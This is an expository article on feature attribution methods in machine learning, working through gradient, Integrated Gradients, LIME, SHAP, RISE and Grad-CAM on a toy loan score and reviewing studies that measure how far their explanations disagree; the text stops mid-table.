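# Comparing feature attribution methods on real tasks, and why their explanations disagree

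## Attribution methods and what each one computes

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to that prediction. The list of scores is called an attribution. A feature can be a column of a table, a word, a pixel, or a patch of similar pixels (a superpixel). A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and two methods applied to the same model and prediction will often rank different features first or give the same feature scores with opposite signs.

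Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector whose i-th entry is the contribution of feature i to the prediction, relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image or a row of averages. They justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Attribution methods disagree partly because this definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and each method defines it differently.

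### Who wants an attribution

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish global explanation, which describes the general patterns a model follows, from local explanation, which gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. A bank that must justify a rejection needs to know what counted against that applicant, which a summary of the whole model won't show. The bank may also want to check for discrimination. Nobody can fully specify fairness in a training objective, so Doshi-Velez and Kim see explanation as a way to reveal what the objective leaves out.

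*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor, who has knowledge the model lacks, can then decide whether to believe the prediction.

Developers use attributions to find faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. The attributions showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On new web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

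In all three settings, the attribution describes the model and doesn't establish how the world works. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of model to recognise people who had had a heart attack, using data from 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a British health database. The models were about equally accurate. For the same participant, LIME showed alcohol consumption pushing the prediction towards a heart attack in two models and away from it in the other two. These explanations don't contradict each other, because each model can use alcohol consumption differently, but they don't show how alcohol affects the heart. Because attributions can vary between models, a fair comparison of methods has to use the same model and the same prediction.

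### A score simple enough to check by hand

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula f = 3·x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is savings in units of 10,000 dollars and x₂ is years in the current job. One applicant has 10,000 dollars and four years in the job, so x = (1, 4) and the score is 7. The average applicant has x = (0.5, 3.5) and a score of 5. The model is linear and fully known, so any difference between two attributions must come from the methods.

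### Methods that use the gradient

The simplest method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each feature:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how much the score would change if a feature changed by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers, producing a saliency map for a given image and class. For the applicant, the gradient is (3, 1), so another 10,000 dollars would add 3 points and another year would add 1.

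In a deep network, the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal, a problem researchers call saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the increase in x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

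(gradient × input)ᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the amount each term adds to the score. If two terms add 3 and 4, their attributions are 3 and 4, which sum to the score of 7. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) accept this interpretation for linear systems but point out a side effect on images. If black has the value 0, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

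Their own method deals with another nuisance, the speckled look of gradient maps. They found that the derivative for a single pixel can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so they average it over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x + noise

SmoothGrad measures the average sensitivity of the score in a small neighbourhood of the input. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise at 10 to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. On the linear score, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so SmoothGrad also returns (3, 1). Anyone reusing the formula should check which version a paper uses, because a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, puts absolute values inside the average, which discards the signs. They note that the signed average is the exact gradient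 of a smoothed model, while the absolute version is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

Integrated Gradients answers the saturation problem by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

Integrated Gradients measures how much of the change from the baseline score to the actual score came from feature i as all features moved together in a straight line. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. On the saturating function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change. This illustrates the sum property, also called completeness or efficiency, which means that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). For the loan applicant, Integrated Gradients gives (3, 4) with a baseline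 of zero and (1.5, 0.5) with the average applicant as the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. It offers four characterisations of its own, each valid within a stated class of methods, but neither these nor the original axioms determine which baseline to use.

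Grad-CAM works only on networks with convolutional layers, so the loan score has no Grad-CAM attribution. Such a layer turns the image into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map Aₖ by the average gradient of the class score over its Z positions, add the weighted maps together, and set negative values to zero:

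wₖ = (1/Z) · Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p), and then Grad-CAM(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ·Aₖ(p))

A Grad-CAM map shows the regions where patterns that favour the class are present. The method is usually applied to the last convolutional layer, which is a 14 by 14 grid in the VGG network tested in the Grad-CAM paper. The map a radiologist sees laid over a scan is therefore an enlargement of 196 numbers, so it can't show fine detail. It also contains no evidence against the class, because the last step sets negative values to zero.

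Two older, related methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, work backward from the output, layer by layer, to assign contributions to the inputs. LRP distributes the score itself, while DeepLIFT distributes the difference between the score and the score at a reference input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LRP as DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero. On the linear score, both methods give the earlier result of (3, 4) when the reference is zero, and DeepLIFT also gives the earlier (1.5, 0.5) when the reference is the average.

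Researchers disagree about whether these two methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues say they can, because the chain rule, which prevents this for gradients, does not hold for finite differences. Sarpong and Commey list the standard variants as not having this problem. The chain-rule argument comes with a concrete counterexample, which seems reason enough for caution.

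### Methods that hide parts of the input

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. It replaces one feature or patch with a baseline value and records the drop:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Feature ablation measures how much the model's output drops when one feature is removed and the others are left unchanged. Replacing the applicant's two values with zero, one at a time, gives drops of 3 and 4.

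RISE hides many parts at once, at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by thousands of random masks M, run the model on every masked copy, and score each pixel by

RISEᵢ = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | Mᵢ = 1 ]

where ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. In words, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also puts it, this is the mean prediction over the masks that keep the pixel. Masking every pixel independently would need far too many samples and can upset the classifier, so RISE draws a coarse random grid, enlarges it smoothly and shifts it by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues used the method on a photo of sheep in which a standard network also detected a cow. The map pointed to the one black sheep.

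RISE scores are easy to misread because only the differences between them carry information. If a mask keeps each of the applicant's two values with probability one half and otherwise sets it to zero, savings score 3 + ½·4 = 5 and years in the job score 4 + ½·3 = 5.5. These scores add up to 10.5, although there are only 7 points to share out, and a third feature that the model ignored would still score 3.5.

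LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces the model near one input with a simple model that a person can read. It describes the input by switches z, where 1 means that a word or superpixel is present and 0 that it is absent. It then flips switches at random, asks the model for its prediction each time, and fits a linear function g to the answers. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

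where the weight π(z) shrinks as the altered input gets further from the original, and the penalty Ω keeps the number of features small. The attributions are the coefficients of g, so each one estimates how much the presence of a feature adds to the prediction in the neighbourhood of this input. With "absent" meaning zero and no penalty, the applicant gets (3, 4). A linear surrogate fitted to the raw values instead of the switches would recover the slopes, (3, 1). So the choice of representation alone can change which feature comes out on top.

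### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It first needs a value function v(S), which says what the model outputs when only the features in the set S are known. A common choice keeps the applicant's own values for S and averages the prediction over the data for the rest. The attribution is then

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

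with d the number of features. The factorials look forbidding but have a simple meaning. Reveal the features one at a time, note how much the prediction moves when feature i appears, and average that movement over all possible orders.

The loan score has two features and so two orders. With nothing known, the prediction is the average, 5. Revealing savings first moves it to 6.5, and revealing the job then moves it to 7, so the steps are 1.5 and 0.5. In the other order the job moves the prediction from 5 to 5.5 and savings move it to 7, which gives the same steps. SHAP therefore returns (1.5, 0.5), and these add up to 7 − 5. Lundberg and Lee state the shortcut for linear models with independent features, φᵢ = wᵢ·(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). (The paper prints the starting value as the intercept of the model, which is 0 here. For the sum to come out right it has to be the average prediction, 5.)

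Once the value function is fixed, the Shapley average is provably the only method that satisfies all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its effect grows. This result doesn't determine which value function to use. When features are correlated, as savings and job tenure probably are, different ways of filling in unknown features lead to different Shapley values.

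Computing Shapley values exactly for d features requires evaluating 2ᵈ sets, which is infeasible for most models. KernelSHAP estimates the values by regression. It switches features on and off as LIME does, then fits a linear function, weighting each set of k features by (d − 1) / [C(d, k)·k·(d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) therefore treats KernelSHAP as a local linear fit with a particular weighting. With four features, a set of one or three gets weight 1/4 and a set of two gets 1/8. LIME's weights favour inputs that are nearly complete, whereas KernelSHAP's favour nearly empty sets just as much. Lundberg and Lee show that the regression does not recover the Shapley values if it uses LIME's weights.

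### One applicant, several answers

| Method | What "absent" means | Savings | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | no baseline | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | zero, implicitly | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME | zero | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| RISE, keeping half | zero | 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| SHAP, Integrated Gradients | average applicant | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

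Savings rank first in the top and bottom rows of the table, and years in the job rank first in the rows between. None of these rankings is wrong, because the methods compute different things. The gradient measures how much one more unit of each feature would change the model's output. The lists that start from zero compare the applicant with somebody who has no savings and has just started work, and the SHAP list compares the applicant with the average one. A refused customer who asks what to change needs the gradient row, while an auditor who asks how this file differs from the usual needs the SHAP row.

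Unlike the other methods, the gradient depends on the units of the inputs. If the bank recorded savings in thousands of dollars, the savings coefficient would fall to 0.3 and the gradient would become (0.3, 1), so the job would now rank first. The SHAP values and the products with the input would not change.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be judged on its plausibility or its faithfulness, and the two are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A system trained on human-written explanations can learn to produce convincing text about a decision that may have nothing to do with how the model made it. The paper calls confusing the two dangerous, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful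 explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

A faithful attribution can also score poorly when it is judged against what people expect. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A map that highlights the road is faithful, but it scores poorly if the test is whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a box that a person drew around the car. Likewise, a loan officer who has always believed that steady employment matters will find the (3, 4) list more convincing than (1.5, 0.5), but this preference isn't evidence about the model.

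Faithfulness does not settle the loan example either, because every row of the table follows exactly from the formula. A deep network has no such formula to check against by eye. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops faithfulness tests, notes that researchers have to use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. It still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

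### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify tests of explanations by how close they come to the explanations' real use. Model-grounded evaluation, which they call functionally grounded, involves no people and computes a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as how fast the model's prediction score falls when a program deletes the highest-scoring pixels. It is easy to run and repeat, but its usefulness depends on how well the proxy reflects explanation quality.

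Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people doing a simplified task. Participants may predict the model's output from an explanation, or say which of two explanations is better. An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is an example. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any attributions, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times and saw only LIME, so the experiment doesn't show whether another method would have done as well.

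Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether explanations help them catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. This level of evaluation requires the most resources and gives the most direct evidence. Less resource-intensive levels can replace it only where their results predict what happens in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim list it as an open problem to determine which computed measures do this for which tasks.

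## Measuring how far two explanations disagree

A reader can see at a glance whether two attributions rank two features differently, such as savings and job tenure in the bank's score. For a credit file with 20 columns or a news item of 40 words, the reader needs a measure of disagreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues asked data scientists what they meant by disagreement, then turned the answers into six measures and applied them to six attribution methods. They reported the work in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2024.

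### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into some form of disagreement. The team recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so the interviewees already took an interest in explanations. A follow-up survey included 12 of the same people. Of the 19 practitioners who answered, 14 saw disagreements in their daily work, and three of the other five had not really paid attention to the issue.

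Of the 25 interviewees, 21 considered the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and they typically looked at the first five to ten. The sign of a contribution mattered to 19 and the order of the top features to 18, and 16 checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary ranked above credit score in a loan approval. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and would trust the prediction only if the explanation had bankruptcy counting towards denial. That preference rests on plausibility, because it comes from the interviewee's knowledge of lending and not from any check on the model.

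Of the 25 people, 24 considered the values from different methods not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up a predicted probability. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) has the same problem, with SHAP values in units of probability and LIME coefficients per standard deviation of the training data. It divides each score by the sum of the absolute scores in the same attribution, so that the resulting shares can be compared.

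Even when two attributions use the same units, a small distance between them can hide a difference in ranking. Suppose one method gives two features 0.30 and 0.29 and another gives them 0.29 and 0.30. The Euclidean distance is only 0.014, but the top feature is different. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes this point about repeated runs of SHAP and recommends measures that compare the top features or the whole ranking.

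### Six measures on one loan decision

Suppose two methods explain why a model gave a loan applicant a low approval score. A negative attribution counts against approval, and features are ranked by the absolute value of their attributions.

| Feature | Explanation A | Rank in A | Explanation B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.40 | 1 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Income | +0.30 | 2 | +0.10 | 4 |
| Late payments | −0.20 | 3 | +0.30 | 2 |
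| Loan size | −0.10 | 4 | +0.15 | 3 |
| Account age | +0.05 | 5 | +0.05 | 5 |

Four of the measures by Krishna and colleagues look only at the k highest-ranked features of each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that the two explanations share, |top-k(A) ∩ top-k(B)| / k.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both.
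- Signed rank agreement counts a shared feature only if both rank and sign match.

At k = 3, the top features are debt, income and late payments in A, and debt, late payments and loan size in B. The two explanations share two of their top three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. Late payments differ in both rank and sign, so only debt counts toward the stricter measures. Rank, sign and signed rank agreement are therefore all 0.33.

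The remaining two measures work on any set of n features that the user selects, including all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. The differences here are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0 in size, so the squares sum to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that have the same order in both explanations. Five features make ten pairs, and A and B reverse two of them (income with late payments, and income with loan size), which gives 0.80.

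Late payments count against the applicant in A and in the applicant's favour in B, the same kind of conflict the interviewee described with bankruptcy. Anyone who reported only the last two numbers would still conclude that the explanations agree fairly well, because those numbers are based on rankings by size, which ignore the sign. The paper's formal definition of rank correlation ranks features "based on explanation E" without specifying whether the sign counts. If the ranks run from the most positive score to the most negative, ρ falls from 0.70 to 0.10 for the same two explanations.

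Feature agreement also depends on k. For k from 1 to 5, the agreement between A and B is 1, 0.50, 0.67, 1 and 1. It always reaches 1 when k covers every feature, so researchers can raise the agreement they report just by choosing a larger k.

Krishna and colleagues also tried softer versions. Weighted rank agreement gives partial credit to a shared feature whose rank differs slightly:

(1/k) · Σ over shared features of [ 1 − |rank in A − rank in B| / k ]

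For the loan, this is (1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56, compared with 0.33 for strict rank agreement. Their other variants compute pairwise agreement and rank correlation over all features in either top-k list. For the loan, these are the first four features, which give a pairwise agreement of 0.67 and a rank correlation of 0.40. On real data, the team found slightly less disagreement with the variants than with the original measures.

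Other papers use the Jaccard index, the number of shared top features divided by the number that appear in either list. For A and B at k = 3, it is 2/4 = 0.50, while feature agreement is 0.67. Both figures describe the same overlap, so comparing a Jaccard index from one paper with a feature agreement from another makes the first pair of methods seem to disagree more than they do. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* adds rank-biased overlap, which compares two ranked lists and gives more weight to differences near the top.

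### How much agreement chance produces

A measured agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much two random rankings of the same d features would agree. Any feature in the top k of one random ranking has probability k/d of being in the top k of the other, so the expected feature agreement is k/d. The probability that both rankings put the same feature at a given position is 1/d, so the expected rank agreement is 1/d for any k. If signs are also random, with plus and minus equally likely, the expected values of the two corresponding sign measures are half as large.

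| Measure | A and B, k = 3 of 5 | Chance, 3 of 5 | Chance, 5 of 7 | Chance, 5 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Sign agreement | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Rank correlation | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

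The feature agreement of 0.67 between A and B is barely above chance. Rescaling it as (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) gives 0.17. The rank correlation looks more convincing, but it is computed from only five features. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, 14 correlate with a given order at 0.70 or more, so a random ranking would correlate that strongly about 12% of the time.

The column for 5 of 7 matches Krishna and colleagues' main experiment on criminal justice data. Each explanation leaves out only two of the seven features, so two lists of five must share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.60, and random rankings average 0.71. The team calls a disagreement non-trivial when any of the five agreement measures is below 0.75, or when the rank correlation is below 0.50. Here, a feature agreement just above 0.75 is hardly better than chance.

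A method's agreement with itself is a useful upper reference for its agreement with other methods. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so rerunning either can change its scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compares each explainer with itself under different random seeds, and counts a change as large only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of this seed noise. If two runs of LIME share 80% of their top features, and LIME and SHAP share 75%, the disagreement between LIME and SHAP is mostly noise. Krishna and colleagues instead increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing much, which took 2,000 samples for the tabular data.

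### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network on each of two tabular datasets, and used one network for text and another for images. Tree models have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could be compared on them.

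COMPAS is a commercial tool that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The dataset has seven features for 4,937 defendants, including age, number of prior crimes and length of stay in jail, and the models had to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant as high or low risk. On the neural network, feature agreement and pairwise agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, but both have high chance levels, so their higher values alone are weak evidence that the methods agree. Rank agreement fell as k increased. Its chance level doesn't depend on k, so the decline suggests that the methods agree better on the first few features than on the rest.

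The results for individual pairs are more informative than the averages. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, for every measure, model and value of k. Pairs with one method from each group consistently disagreed. The four methods had already split this way on the bank's linear score when the baseline was zero.

Averages also hide disagreements about individual defendants. Six methods make 15 pairs, and for 14 of them the rank correlation was negative on multiple defendants. The two methods in such a pair may still agree on average, even though they rank the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

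The follow-up survey was a check on whether the measures capture what people notice. Participants saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and judged how far they agreed. They chose "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree" in 68% of responses, but the team had picked pairs with high disagreement, so that percentage doesn't estimate how often methods conflict. (An appendix describes the selection as maximising rank correlation, presumably a slip, since that would have favoured agreement.) The differences between pairs are better evidence. Everyone who saw the plain gradient next to SmoothGrad thought the two agreed at least to some extent, while everyone who saw it next to Integrated Gradients thought they disagreed.

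German Credit has 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were lower than on COMPAS for both the logistic regression and the neural network. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because more features allow more possible rankings. The chance level supports this explanation, since it drops from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on German Credit, so part of the gap may come from the measure itself. Their extra experiment also supports this. They added two datasets, the larger with 128 features, and used only rank correlation and pairwise agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically between 7 and 128 features, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

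Explanations of the neural network also disagreed at least as much as those of the logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues think this is because complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors. That's a reasonable guess, but the comparison covers only two models on two small datasets. Methods can also disagree when none of them is wrong, as they did on the bank's linear score.

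Disagreement was greater on text. The model was a recurrent network that sorted news sentences into four topics with 91% accuracy. Each method scored individual words, and the comparison used the top 11 (k = 11), about a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Chance would give roughly 0.02 for a sentence of about 44 words, so the methods weren't entirely unrelated, but an analyst comparing two lists would rarely find the same word in the same place. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input, well above the 0.25 expected by chance. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113.

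*Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier study of text models by Neely and colleagues, found much the same with a partly different set of methods. It compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, two variants of SHAP for neural networks, and explanations derived from attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each word. It tested two network architectures on tasks with either one text or a pair of texts as input. In most cases none of the methods agreed, as measured by Kendall's τ, the fraction of feature pairs that two explanations rank in the same order minus the fraction they rank in reverse order.

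Krishna and colleagues found both the best and the worst agreement in their experiment on images, where they explained a standard image classifier's predictions for 1,449 photos. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two random maps would have.

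The comparison changes both the methods and the size of the features, so it doesn't show that LIME and KernelSHAP are more reliable. The superpixels came from hand-made segmentation maps, which outline whole objects, so a photo has few of them and their order can't differ much. The pixel ranking covers tens of thousands of features, most of which hardly matter to the prediction, and their arbitrary order counts as much as that of the important ones. A fairer test would add up the pixel scores within each superpixel before comparing. Krishna and colleagues conclude only that disagreement may depend heavily on how finely one divides the image.

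Results this uneven are hard to summarize in one figure. Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks, but the published text uses 0.50 as the threshold for non-trivial disagreement and gives the correlations pair by pair. A median would in any case tell an analyst little about the two methods being compared, since some pairs correlate at 0.90 and others at 0.001.

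### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies confirm that methods built in similar ways agree most. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.96 between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input for models that use brain scans. Correlations between Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient were as low as −0.35. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied five methods to a language model that classifies medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME, which both alter the input, agreed most, but their average agreement was only 0.31. The average between SHAP and an attention-based method was 0.19. Agreement between LIME and occlusion fell to 0.036 where the text had no dominant clinical term.

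Any figure for agreement should be reported with the number of features and the agreement expected by chance. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared six of its top ten features with several versions of SHAP on German Credit. Two random top-ten lists from 20 features share five on average, and share six or more about a third of the time, so this result is hardly evidence of agreement. Even KernelSHAP and a version of SHAP for tree models, which both compute Shapley values, chose the same ten features but gave only seven of them the same rank.

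*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) shows the opposite problem, where high overlap hides a disagreement about the most important feature. The paper ranks features for a credit risk model over the whole dataset. SHAP and LIME share eight of their top ten, but LIME's first feature, whether the applicant owns a home outright, is eleventh for SHAP. Over the eight shared features τ is 0.43, so 20 of the 28 pairs have the same order, and with so few features this doesn't differ significantly from zero. The calculation also leaves out home ownership, the most striking disagreement, because it isn't in SHAP's top ten. Rankings from five different models agreed better, with an average τ of 0.78, so changing the explanation method seems to have altered the order more than changing the model did.

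High agreement also occurs, usually on small tables. *CID* (2025) measured feature agreement on a diabetes dataset with k = 4 and got 0.84 between SHAP and LIME. The paper's own method, which derives importance from altered inputs that change the prediction, scored 0.53 against LIME. If the dataset is the usual diabetes table for classification, which has eight measurements, chance would give 0.50. SHAP and LIME would then still agree well after correcting for chance, but the new method's top features would be nearly unrelated to LIME's.

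*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compares the regions that Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP highlight in images of blood smears. It measures their overlap by intersection over union, which is the Jaccard index applied to areas. The overlap averaged 0.58 over the three pairs of methods, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Both figures come from a small pilot set, and the overlap also depends on the cut-off that turns a graded map into a highlighted region.

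Disagreement between attribution methods can affect systems that use attributions. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses them to judge whether a language model's written explanations are consistent with its answers. LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same explanations for 10,880 examples of commonsense questions. They put the same explanation first only about 20% of the time, although their top three often overlapped. A developer who trains a model to give explanations that are consistent according to one method therefore can't assume they will be consistent according to the other.

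### Agreement and correctness

*Order in the Court* rejects agreement between attribution methods as a test of quality, on both empirical and theoretical grounds. Researchers had applied this test to attention weights, defending or rejecting them as explanations according to how well they correlated with other attribution methods. But a correlation with LIME could show that attention is faithful only if LIME were known to be faithful, and when the reference methods disagree with one another, the result depends on which one the researcher picks.

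Going with the majority of methods doesn't solve this. On the bank's score, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LIME gave identical lists because they shared a baseline of zero, so their agreement isn't evidence against SHAP, which used the average applicant as its baseline. The brain study also cautions that its correlation of 0.96 shows consistency between two related summaries of the gradient, but doesn't establish that they are faithful to the model.

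Irrelevant features can also inflate agreement. Most methods give low scores to most of the words in a long sentence, and a measure that includes every word counts these shared low scores as agreement. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) therefore leaves out any word that no method places in its top k.

Low agreement is more useful because it can serve as a warning. In one malaria image, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge, LIME highlighted the parasite's body, and SHAP spread its scores widely. The average overlap was 0.29, low enough for the proposed system to send the prediction to a human reviewer. The same rule would not flag an image in which all three maps highlighted the artefact, even though a prediction that really relied on a stain would most need review.

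## Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Attribution methods define "contribution" differently because they differ in a few choices. Models with only two features are enough to show how each choice affects the scores.

### The choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods by five choices:

- The value function sets what the model outputs when only some features are known. It matters most for SHAP.
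- The reference, or baseline, is what the method compares the input with.
- The path is the route from the baseline to the input along which Integrated Gradients and its relatives collect gradients.
- The perturbation distribution sets which altered inputs LIME, occlusion or RISE will try.
- The conservation rule sets what quantity LRP or DeepLIFT passes back through the layers of a network.

*Explaining by Removing* covers a narrower class, the methods that hide features and record what happens to the model. It describes 26 of them by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the effect. Six of the 26 show the range:

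| Method | Removes features by | Measures | Summarises by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | setting them to zero | prediction | removing one at a time |
| RISE | setting them to zero | prediction | averaging over masks that keep the feature |
| LIME for images | setting them to default values | prediction | fitting a linear model |
| KernelSHAP | drawing values from the data, ignoring correlations | prediction | Shapley value |
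| PredDiff | drawing values that fit the known features | prediction | removing one at a time |
| LossSHAP | drawing values that fit the known features | prediction error | Shapley value |

Any entry in one column can be combined with any entry in another, and the paper builds more than 60 new methods this way. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter presentation of the same framework, calls it remarkable that so many researchers arrived at feature removal somewhat independently. The table shows that switching methods can change several things at once. Occlusion and KernelSHAP differ both in how they remove features and in how they summarise the effect, so either difference could explain a disagreement between them.

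"The prediction" can mean a classifier's log-odds or its probability, and the same method can give different attributions for each. Suppose the log-odds are −2 when two features are absent, and each feature adds 3. When both are present, removing either one lowers the log-odds by 3, so occlusion gives each a score of 3, and the scores add up to the full change of 6. The probability rises from 0.12 with neither feature to 0.98 with both, but removing either one lowers it only to 0.73. Occlusion now gives each feature a score of 0.25, which leaves 0.36 of the increase unattributed.

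### Interactions and redundant features

Suppose two models both output 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | f = x₁·x₂ | f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
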